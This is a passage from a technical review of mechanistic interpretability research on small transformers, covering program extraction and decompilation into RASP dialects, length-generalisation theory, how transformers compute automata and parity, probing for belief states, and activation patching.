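- For each feed-forward network, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data.

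They then work backward from the output, dropping terms with very small weights and replacing each remaining variable with its copy rule or formula until only the inputs are left.

For the task `parity_last2`, the model receives 0s and 1s and has to return 1 if the last two inputs differ. Call them x and y. The extracted program has two heads that both copy the previous input y, and one feed-forward formula:

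$$v = 3.57\,(y - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.10\,y + 0.07\,y$$

With these rounded coefficients, the output expands to about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. This is very close to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are equal. The raw program is hard to recognise as parity until it is simplified.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues compare their results with MIPS, a method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024. MIPS extracts programs from recurrent networks. It uses an autoencoder to convert a network's hidden states into integers and then searches for formulas that connect them. The table shows the accuracy of the extracted programs:

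| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `sum_last2`, `diff_last2`, `sum`, `freebody`, `gravity`, `spring` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `parity_last2`, `maximum_prev2`, `minimum_prev2`, `unique_prev2`, `abs`, `abs_of_diff` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `bitwise_and`, `bitwise_or`, `bitwise_not`, `bitwise_xor`, `bit_dot_prod_mod_2` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `parity`, `parity_zeros`, `add_mod_3` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `bit_addition` | 1.00 | 0.99 |
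| `balanced_parenthesis` | not solved | 0.98 |
| `div_3` | not solved | 0.67 |
| `magnetic` | not solved | 0.02 |
| Five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average | not applicable | typical error from 0.0000004 to 0.009 |

On the 24 tasks with whole numbers, MIPS solves 21 perfectly and the Discrete Transformer 20. However, the Discrete Transformer also handles decimal numbers, which MIPS cannot represent. The selection of tasks somewhat favours the Discrete Transformer, because Zhang, Bi and colleagues left out the MIPS benchmark tasks whose rules their symbolic operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes.

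Two of the near misses may be little better than constant answers. For `div_3`, the root mean squared error is 0.469. If the right answer is 1 in a third of cases and 0 otherwise, a program that always returns 1/3 has an error of 0.471 and, after rounding, an accuracy of 0.67, so the extracted program may have learnt nothing about division. A constant answer could also explain the 0.98 on balanced brackets if only about 2 per cent of the test inputs were balanced.

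The perfect score on `parity` is also surprising because transformers in the earlier experiments failed to track parity on long strings. A likely explanation is that the model receives its earlier outputs as inputs. It must receive them in the `spring` task, where the usual extracted formula is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, with y for outputs and x for inputs. If the same is true of `parity`, the model only has to combine the last output with the new input, which is the same problem as `parity_last2`. A network that doesn't receive its earlier outputs has to keep track of the parity itself. Zhang, Bi and colleagues point out that tasks in which a state has to pass along the whole input may require more layers as the input gets longer.

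The `spring` task also shows how much the learnt program depends on the architecture. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues hid the two previous outputs, the model learnt the formula yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. This follows from using the usual formula to replace its own yₜ₋₁ term, so both formulas are correct. Similarly, the model normally computes the maximum of two numbers with a feed-forward network, but without feed-forward networks it learnt an attention head that copies the larger number.

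### Relevance to ordinary transformers

The results support the objection that these models show what researchers can train to be readable rather than what ordinary transformers do. Zhang, Bi and colleagues changed the extracted algorithm by changing the restrictions, so the program a restricted model learns is weak evidence about an unrestricted one. In the Tracr experiments, the compressed sorting model lost its original encoding as soon as gradient descent had a little freedom. Ordinary transformers are also more accurate on harder tasks, so they may well use computations that the restricted versions cannot express or learn.

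Defenders reply that the models serve as testbeds, because researchers can check whether an interpretation method explains a compiled transformer correctly. *Tracr* reports that Conmy and colleagues have used compiled models to evaluate a method that automatically finds the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Because writing suitable programs by hand is slow, *TracrBench* uses language models to write them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses 121 compiled RASP programs.

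Compiled transformers are useful for testing extraction methods, but only to a limited extent. A method can pass the test by exploiting the tidy layout of compiled weights and then fail on trained models, which is why Tracr's developers call such tests a minimum bar. They add that a method might also depend on features that only trained models have. Failure on compiled models is therefore not conclusive either, though it would at least need an explanation.

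Another possible defence of Transformer Programs is that they could replace ordinary transformers, and so would not have to explain them. This already works for histograms of up to seven symbols, with a correct answer for every possible input. Lee and colleagues used more balanced training data and larger models to raise the share of correct answers on addition from 2.7 to 76.3 per cent. That is still far too low for adding numbers of at most two digits. To learn what ordinary transformers compute, one has to start from their weights, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

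## Programs recovered from ordinarily trained transformers

Huang and colleagues train transformers with the same architecture as GPT-2, but much smaller, in the usual way. They first rewrite a trained model as an equivalent program, which can be millions of lines long. They then delete every part the model doesn't need, and the remaining program is often short enough to read. They had a theoretical reason to expect short programs from some models but not from others.

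### Short programs and long inputs

Some transformers that learn a task on short inputs stay correct on much longer ones, while others fail on inputs only slightly longer than those they were trained on. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer generalises to longer inputs if the task has a short RASP program. This is plausible because the same program works at every length, so a model that has learnt it doesn't need to learn anything new for longer inputs.

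Researchers prove results of this kind using a more restricted language, C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that satisfy a condition, adds and subtracts such counts, and tests whether the result reaches a threshold. For example, it can test whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on every function that a C-RASP program defines.

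The proof assumes an idealised form of training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that eventually settles on one algorithm. The theorem gives no bound on how long the training inputs have to be. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, although an exponential bound holds for a restricted part of the language. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation so far.

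*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that a C-RASP program of depth k can define a language if and only if a transformer with k layers and fixed numerical precision can recognise it. These results concern what transformers can compute and what they are expected to learn, but they don't show that any particular trained model runs such a program.

### D-RASP

Huang and colleagues designed a new dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), as the language for their extracted programs. Every program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` holds a list with one entry for every symbol in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for all others. The variable `pos` does the same for the position itself. There are four operations:

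- `select` takes a query variable, a key variable and a matrix, and gives a score to each pair of positions. If both variables are `token`, the matrix entry in row b and column a is the score that a position with the symbol b gives to a position with the symbol a. A simpler version ignores the query and scores only the key.
- `aggregate` adds the scores from one or more selectors, turns them into weights and takes a weighted average of a variable.
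- `element_wise_op` applies a function to one or more variables at each position separately.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

The final prediction comes from the sum of all these logits. If α(i, j) is the total score that position i gives to position j, then `aggregate` turns a variable w into

$$v(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{e^{\alpha(i,j)}}{\sum_{s \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s)}}\; w(j).$$

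This is the softmax formula used in real attention. It is the main difference from the original RASP, which either selects a position or leaves it out. D-RASP can therefore reproduce a trained attention head exactly, but a line of the program may contain a large matrix of arbitrary numbers.

Huang and colleagues also prove that D-RASP programs compute exactly the functions that C-RASP defines if they round their intermediate results, restrict the matrix entries to minus infinity and the logarithms of positive fractions, and don't use `pos`.

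### The exact translation

The residual stream starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score is a product of two such sums, one for the query and one for the key, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line, whose matrix is a product of the model's weight matrices. The head's output likewise splits into an average of the earlier tokens and an average of the earlier positions.

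The next layer receives these averages along with the original variables, and the translation again splits the layer's scores and outputs. Each variable represents one route that information can take through the network. Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the variables, each multiplied by a known matrix, add up to the residual stream.

This works only if every operation between the variables is linear, and layer normalisation is not. GPT-2 applies it before each attention and position-wise part. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the terms in the sum at once, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that constants can replace this division with a negligible effect on the model's outputs. The translation is exact only if the replacement has no effect.

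The number of variables grows exponentially with depth. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer turns every variable into five, the original and one average per head. If the translation also gives each variable its own position-wise operation, the number doubles again, so it grows tenfold per layer. Each head needs a selector for every pair of variables, which makes the number of selectors grow a hundredfold:

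| Layer | Variables before it | Lines it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |

A one-layer model gives a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model gives a program of 16,201,616 lines, counting one `project` line for each final variable and two closing lines. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

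### Simplifying the program

Nobody could write out such a program in full, so Huang and colleagues prune coarse parts before splitting the rest into finer ones. They first prune connections between whole components, such as from one attention head to another. They then split the surviving connections into separate routes and prune those, and finally prune the individual `select` terms.

Each connection has a gate that training can open or close. Training minimises both the difference between the output probabilities of the pruned and original models and the expected number of open gates. A closed gate replaces the signal with a vector that is the same for every input and position, so the connection carries no information. The method learns these vectors together with the gates and the constants that replace the division in layer normalisation. Huang and colleagues vary the weight on the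 number of open gates to obtain programs ranging from long and accurate to short and less accurate.

A position-wise layer is hard to read if it mixes several variables. Huang and colleagues therefore try to replace such a layer with a sum of smaller networks that each take one variable, and refit these networks to reproduce the model's output. In the published programs, 88 per cent of the position-wise operations have only one input.

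The last step replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. The library includes the identity matrix, which matches equal symbols, a shifted version of it that selects the previous position, and a function that keeps only the largest entry of a list. Where nothing in the library fits, the method pushes the matrix entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

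Huang and colleagues measure fidelity by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that mattered in training. They call a decompilation successful if some program reaches 90 per cent, and then choose the shortest such program. This threshold is strict for long answers because, if errors were independent, matching 90 per cent of 100-token answers would require agreement on about 99.9 per cent of individual tokens.

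### Which models could be decompiled

The tests cover 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 regular languages. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalisation on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they tried models with one, two or four layers and many combinations of other settings, and kept the one that generalised best. They count a model as generalising if it gets at least 90 per cent of answers completely right at lengths of 101 to 150.

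| Best model for each task | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, generalises | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, does not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages, generalises | 14 | 9 |
| Regular languages, does not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures are parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. For some algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues also included models with other architectures and checkpoints from intermediate stages of training, for a total of 31 models. They could decompile all 13 models that generalised and none of the other 18. Two training runs produced 13 of the 31 models, so the results are weaker evidence than 31 separately trained models would provide.

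The match threshold partly explains this pattern. The program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 symbols. If the model fails on inputs longer than 50 symbols, its answers to them may be erratic, and a short program can hardly reproduce erratic answers, even if it describes the model perfectly on the lengths the model can handle.

### Counting symbols

The simplest interesting program finds the most frequent letter in a string. Apart from a setting that makes it ignore special markers, it reads:

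```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so all positions get equal weight and `a1` holds the share of each symbol. The second line uses these shares directly as scores for the next token, so the most frequent letter gets the highest score. The one-layer model's 56-line program and the four-layer model's program of more than 16 million lines both shrank to essentially this one.

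The program for brackets nested at most four deep is almost as short. The letter a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each step, the model has to say which symbols may come next and whether the string may end:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The program needs the number of open brackets, but averaging only gives shares. As in Tracr's compiled models, the start marker, here called BOS, makes counting possible. Dividing the difference between the shares of a and b by the share of BOS gives the current depth. On the input "BOS a a b" this works as follows:

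| Input so far | Share of BOS | Share of a | Share of b | Depth | Permitted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| BOS a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | a, b |
| BOS a a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | a, b |
| BOS a a b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |

The position-wise operation in the second line permits a while the depth is below four, b while it is above zero, and the end token only when it is zero. The operation is still a small neural network because nothing in the library could replace it. Huang and colleagues explain in a blog post how they inferred its rule from its behaviour, such as the logit for the end token being positive only when a and b are balanced.

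This reading may also explain why the model's accuracy falls from 100 per cent on strings of up to 100 symbols to 98.3 per cent on strings of 101 to 150. One step of depth changes the difference in shares by 1/4 in the last row of the table, but by less than 0.007 after 150 symbols, which is harder for a fixed network to detect.

The program ignores the order of the symbols. On the invalid string "ba", the depth is again zero at the end, so by the rule above the program would let the string end there. The training and test data for the regular languages contain only valid strings, so the match accuracy doesn't show whether the transformer makes the same mistake. This is the problem with garbage states again. Having only valid strings also makes some of the successes easy. For strings of 1s, the program is a constant that always permits a 1 or the end. Two of the other eight programs only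 look up the current symbol in a table, so three of the nine decompiled models need no attention.

### Copying and sorting

In the copying task, the model receives a list of different numbers and a separator and has to repeat the list. The extracted program works much like the Transformer Program that looked up the number after a letter. In a first round of attention, every position stores the previous token. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the model has just repeated the 7:

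| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 |
| Previous token | – | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |

In the second round, the program searches from position 5 for a position whose previous token is 7. Only position 2 matches, so the program copies the 3 there. A special rule starts the copy after the separator. After the final 9, no number is left to copy, so a constant that favours the end marker determines the output.

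This mechanism is called an induction head, and Olsson and colleagues found it in real language models in 2022. Zhou and colleagues had predicted it for this task. The mechanism depends on every number being different, because otherwise several positions would match.

When numbers may repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers may not, the model has to match the last two tokens. Huang and colleagues decompiled the model at two stages of one such training run. After 3,300 steps, the program compares the two tokens separately and adds the scores. The fully trained model combines three neighbouring tokens into one variable with over 4,000 entries. Both models are correct on more than 99 per cent of the longest inputs, so further training changed the mechanism without noticeably improving the results, and a surrogate based only on correct outputs could not have revealed the change.

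Sorting takes a single layer because the model produces one number at a time. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and the separator, it must output 4, 9, 10, 15. The selector gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so after producing 9 the model attends mainly to 10. The position-wise operation keeps only the largest entry of the resulting average. After the separator, the smallest number gets the highest score. After 15 there is no larger number, so attention spreads out, which makes the position-wise operation output the end marker.

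The sorting program has only five lines, but one contains a matrix with over 22,000 entries and another contains a neural network. The library replaced neither. Huang and colleagues worked out the algorithm from heat maps and sample inputs. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how easy a D-RASP program is to understand.

### How closely the programs match

For the nine regular languages, the finished programs match the models on 98 to 100 per cent of inputs. The algorithmic tasks are less uniform. The table shows match accuracy after pruning and after the library replacements. For each task, Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with the same settings but different random seeds:

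| Task | Match after pruning | Match when finished | Seeds that generalise | Seeds decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 0.98 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
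| Copy, all pairs different | 0.94 | 0.91 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, all numbers different | 0.92 | 0.94 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy in reverse | 0.96 | 0.95 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The program for interleaved strings falls well below 90 per cent match accuracy because Huang and colleagues apply that threshold to the pruned program, then accept library replacements that keep at least 95 per cent of the pruned program's accuracy. A different model for the same task, with four layers of one head each, gave a simpler program that matches 97 per cent of the time.

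The figures for plain copying are inconsistent. The finished program solves the task on practically every test input, and the transformer is at least 99 per cent accurate in every range of lengths. They give the same answer whenever both are right, so they should agree on at least 98 per cent of inputs, but the reported agreement is 94 per cent. The scores probably come from different samples.

A 90 per cent match can also hide a systematic difference. Most tasks use roughly equal numbers of inputs of each length, so a program could be wrong on every input longer than 135 symbols and still pass. Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense.

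Results from different seeds weaken the link between generalisation and decompilation. At least three models generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three others could be decompiled but did not generalise. Where decompilation worked, the programs were often similar. On the most frequent letter task, the ten models had seven different pruned structures but all gave the same program, because the program does not depend on which head or layer performs the computation. On reverse copying, nine models gave four different programs, and even among models with the same pruned structure, the average correlation between their matrices was only 0.67.

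### Does a failure show that there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't generalise probably relies on a complicated mix of heuristics, so the method shouldn't be expected to recover a program from it. They regard such failures as a finding about transformers rather than a fault of the method. They concede that the method may miss a short program if layer normalisation matters or a position-wise layer cannot be split, but they consider this uncommon.

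It was uncommon for the algorithmic tasks but not for the regular languages, where the method failed on five of the 14 models that generalised. All five had perfect accuracy in every range of lengths. The languages were:

- strings without 000;
- brackets nested at most three deep;
- repetitions of aaaa;
- repetitions of abab;
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0.

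In all five cases, replacing the division in layer normalisation with constants reduced the match below 90 per cent.

Changing the four to a three in the depth-four program gives a short program for the depth-three bracket task. The models for depths 2, 4 and 12 all count brackets in similar ways, although two of them give a and b unequal weights, which makes their programs longer. The depth-three model has one layer and one head, like the depth-two model. It could have learnt something quite different, but a failed decompilation is weak evidence for that.

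Every transformer of this kind technically has a short D-RASP program, because a D-RASP variable can have any number of entries and an element-wise operation can apply any function. One could put layer normalisation inside such an operation and leave the residual stream as one opaque variable. A one-layer model with one head would then need only about six lines, but they would be unreadable. The method searches for a short program whose variables stand for tokens and positions, and its failure means only that it did not find one.

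Huang and colleagues offer better evidence for their view than the failures themselves. They repeated the first stage of pruning on the failed models, this time keeping the original layer normalisation. Most of these models still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent. So for most of them, at least, layer normalisation is not the only obstacle, although a densely connected model could still follow a simple rule.

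They also tried six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond it, and required the program to match the model only on the training lengths. Three could now be decompiled, so these models do have a compact program for the inputs they handle well, which the original test had missed. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still reduced the match almost to zero. A program restricted to short inputs can explain how the model gets those inputs right, although, as Huang and colleagues point out, it cannot explain why the model fails on long ones.

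The failure on the language with the 2s best supports the theory, since C-RASP cannot express that language. The model's perfect score on it may be misleading, because the test strings were not designed to be difficult.

Huang and colleagues defend the layer normalisation assumption by citing Baroni and colleagues (2025), who removed layer normalisation from language models with little loss in performance. But the removal required fine-tuning, which changes the model, so the result doesn't show that the original weights satisfy the assumption.

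Even a successfully decompiled program still needs human interpretation. The library replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the position-wise ones. *Decompiling Transformers*, LaCoCo Lab's interactive page for the study, shows the rest as matrices and sample values next to each line of code. Readers have to guess the rule behind them, and the match accuracy applies to the program, not to a reader's summary of it.

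### Programs and circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for circuits rather than programs. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to produce a certain behaviour, usually for inputs of one fixed form. Huang and colleagues use the same pruning techniques as circuit researchers, and their first stage produces an ordinary circuit, which they then turn into a program.

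In the copying task, the number to copy can be anywhere in the list. A circuit that treats each position separately would need a connection from every position to the output, and a longer list would need a new circuit. The program replaces these connections with one instruction to find the position whose previous token equals the current one. It also describes what each remaining head does, whereas a circuit only identifies the heads that matter.

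Circuits and programs recovered from ordinarily trained transformers have no known correct answer to check them against. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) argues that the clearest ground truth for circuits still comes from benchmarks built around known circuits.

### Larger models and other position encodings

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They think it more likely that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, such as induction heads. Testing this would be difficult because, with GPT-2's vocabulary, a single selector that compares tokens with tokens would have about 2.5 billion entries, and a variable that combines three tokens would be far larger.

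Another obstacle is that the method assumes absolute position encodings, which add a fixed vector for each position. Huang and colleagues chose them because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for them, and note that many of their programs don't use positions. Many newer language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, with rotary encodings, the matrix linking query and key depends on the distance between them. One D-RASP selector would therefore need a separate matrix for every distance.

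Rotary encodings also change the theory. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, prove that transformers could track positions in repeating cycles at every length if all the rotations were periodic. Conventional rotary encodings never repeat exactly, and they let a model look back a fixed number of steps only within a range limited by numerical precision. The copying program, which looks back one step, might therefore carry over, but the program for strings with an even number of a's probably would not, because it tells odd lengths from even ones by comparing the current position with the start marker's.

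No preprint up to October 2026 seems to apply D-RASP to larger models or rotary encodings. The closest work on language models is *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which produces short programs that predict the attention patterns of individual heads. The programs' average overlap with the real patterns reaches 99 per cent for some models. Such a program can replace a head's attention pattern, but it does not explain how the model uses the information the head collects.

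*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) has a language model write human-readable transformer weights rather than extracting programs from trained ones. The resulting models solve the algorithmic tasks perfectly on hidden test data, mostly by translating known algorithms. On language tasks they are less accurate and rely on crude rules, such as reversing the sentiment after a negation. This is consistent with the doubt about extracting programs from whole language models, but weights written to be readable are not evidence of what ordinary training produces.

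## Evidence from inside the model: whether it computes as the automaton does

An automaton can match a transformer on every string and still be a poor description of how the transformer works. The automaton takes one step per symbol, while the transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each step required its own layer, a 12-layer transformer could simulate the automaton for only 12 symbols. A 12-layer transformer that is correct on strings of 100 symbols must therefore compute the automaton's states in some other way.

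### One automaton, several algorithms

Parity is the simplest example. Its automaton has two states, even and odd. The symbol 1 switches the state and 0 leaves it alone. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe several ways for a transformer to compute an automaton's states. The table applies three of them to the string 10110110, which contains five 1s:

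| Method | Intermediate results | Layers for 8 symbols | Layers for 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, odd, odd | 8 | 1,000 |
| Tree | switch, keep, switch, switch; then switch, keep; then switch | 3 | 10 |
| Counting | five 1s | 1 | 1 |

The step-by-step method copies the automaton, with one layer for each symbol.

The tree method works because every stretch of a string has a fixed effect on the states. For example, the stretch 10 switches the state and 11 keeps it. A layer can therefore combine the effects of two neighbouring stretches without information about the starting state. Each layer doubles the length of the stretches, so ten layers cover 1,024 symbols. The method works for any finite automaton. In the three-state automaton for strings without 00, the stretch 01 leads from A back to A, and from B or C to C. The middle layers then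 hold lists like this one, which give the resulting state for each possible starting state, and the automaton's current state may appear only near the end.

Counting takes even fewer steps. One attention head weights all positions equally, which gives the fraction of 1s, and the next position-wise layer uses that fraction to compute whether the number of 1s is odd. L* would return the same two-state machine for all three methods.

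Liu and colleagues call a method a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. They prove that many automata have shortcuts with a fixed number of layers, using a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break these automata down into counters and simple memory cells. The main exceptions are automata that have to track arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects. A shortcut with a fixed number of layers for these would settle a major open question in complexity theory in the way most researchers don't expect.

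Trained transformers seem to find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate. The models had too few layers to use a separate one for each symbol. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the models use the constructions from their proofs, but they found one clear match, in a task that tracks a walker in a corridor with walls like those in the languages G2 and G3. Some heads attended to the last time the walker was at the left or right wall, as in the paper's two-layer construction for this task.

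### Why Parity is hard

A transformer that counts needs a position-wise layer that reverses its answer with every additional 1, which on a string of 100 symbols raises the share of 1s by just 0.01. The layer has no built-in way to tell odd from even, so it has to learn the answer for each count separately. Some counts are so rare that a million random strings of 100 symbols will probably include none with fewer than 25 1s or more than 75.

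The errors that Liu and colleagues observed fit this explanation. Their transformers, trained on strings with about as many 1s as 0s, became less accurate as the proportion moved away from one half, and did worst on counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but did not solve the problem. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, were perfectly accurate in all these tests. Counting would also explain how Adriaensen and Maene extracted the correct parity machine from transformers that fail on long strings, since short strings contain only familiar counts.

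Li and Cotterell give a theoretical reason in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (2025). They study transformers without position encodings that compute with a fixed number of digits. When a head spreads its attention over too many positions, each weight becomes small enough to round to zero, so the head can't count beyond some limit. They prove that these transformers recognise exactly the languages whose smallest DFA never returns to a state it has left. The smallest DFA for Parity moves back and forth between its two states, so these transformers can't recognise Parity.

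In Li and Cotterell's experiments, transformers were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The best of 15 runs on Parity reached 52.1 per cent accuracy, while the best runs on all five languages within the theoretical limit reached 100 per cent. Training must be part of the reason for the failure on Parity. Rounding cannot explain it, because the test strings were kept short enough for a head to attend to every position, and the models' precision still allowed the task at these lengths.

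The theorem also excludes the bracket languages D1 and D2, on which the best runs reached 87.7 and 83.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues' transformers did much better on similar languages, but they had position encodings and were tested on shorter strings that were always valid.

### Reading the state from the activations

Researchers usually look for an automaton's states in a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state at one position from the activations there. If the probe is accurate on new strings, the activations contain the state in a form that the probe can decode.

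Li and Cotterell did this in the experiment with three small language models described earlier. In the language LDP-1, every string contains an a, with no b before the first a and no c after it. LDP-2 is a longer version with two such turning points. RDP-1 is the mirror image of LDP-1, with no b before the last a and no c after it. Its automaton is harder to follow because any a might be the last. If a c comes after an a, another a must come later, and the automaton must return to an earlier state.

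For LDP-1 and LDP-2, which the models had learnt perfectly, a linear probe separated the states without error. For RDP-1, which even the best model had not fully learnt, the activations for different states overlapped. The probe first reduced the activations to two dimensions so that Li and Cotterell could plot them, which could have caused some of the overlap. But a non-linear probe didn't separate the states perfectly either.

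These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models compute as the automata do, because in all three automata each state permits a different set of next symbols. A model that always predicts the right set has to separate the states somewhere before its output, whichever algorithm it uses. A better test would use states that permit the same next symbols and differ only in what can follow later.

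### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, ran such a test with text from hidden Markov models. An observer who knows the hidden Markov model but sees only its output can't always tell which hidden state the model is in. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every symbol. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state.

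A simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two symbols are 01, the next is the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the first two are 10, the 0 is either the random bit, followed by a 0, or the start of a cycle, followed by a 1. These cases are equally likely, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. The observer therefore makes the same prediction after 01 and 10, despite having different beliefs about the position in the cycle. If the next symbol is 0, the predictions then differ, because 010 must be followed by 0 and 100 by 1.

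The update is a step of a weighted automaton, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}.$$

Here η is the old belief, x the new symbol, T⁽ˣ⁾ its matrix and **1** a column of ones.

The first experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. It leads to infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. No finite PDFA can give each belief its own state, although a vector of three probabilities can store any of them. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-number residual stream to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

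A linear map from 64 numbers might fit a pattern that isn't there. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, where the error was similar. They also randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the map fitted to the shuffled data sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, however, the next-symbol probabilities largely determine the belief, so a model would need most of this information anyway to predict accurately. The second process, RRXOR, repeatedly writes two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It avoids this problem because many of its 36 beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities. No single layer of the transformer contained all the beliefs, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the activations closely followed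 those between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only weakly followed those between the next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31).

The transformer therefore distinguishes prefixes that differ only in their later continuations, much as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, although its next prediction does not require this. But Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model uses the beliefs or updates them with anything like the formula above. A transformer could instead reach the same belief by combining stretches of the string in a tree. These results come from processes with three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues expect natural language to have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions.

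### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a probe can often read the current token from a late layer, even if the model stopped using it much earlier. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it and seeing whether the output changes.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that track the order of three or five objects. They fine-tuned pretrained language models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each. After each rearrangement, the model has to give the current order. An automaton for this task has six states with three objects and 120 with five.

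Their main technique is activation patching, which works as follows:

1. They run the model on a sequence and record its activations and its answer.
2. They change the first rearrangement, so that the correct final order is different, and run the model again.
3. They repeat the second run, but replace the activations of the first few positions in one layer with those recorded in the first run.
4. They check whether the model returns to its original answer.

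If it does, the replaced activations carried the effect of the first rearrangement at that layer. How many positions one has to replace depends on the algorithm. For a sequence of eight rearrangements, the numbers would be:

| Layers completed | Step by step | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the step-by-step method, the effect moves one position to the right with each layer, while in the tree method the distance doubles with each layer. If the model computed every result in parallel within its first few layers, one would have to replace all eight positions after that.

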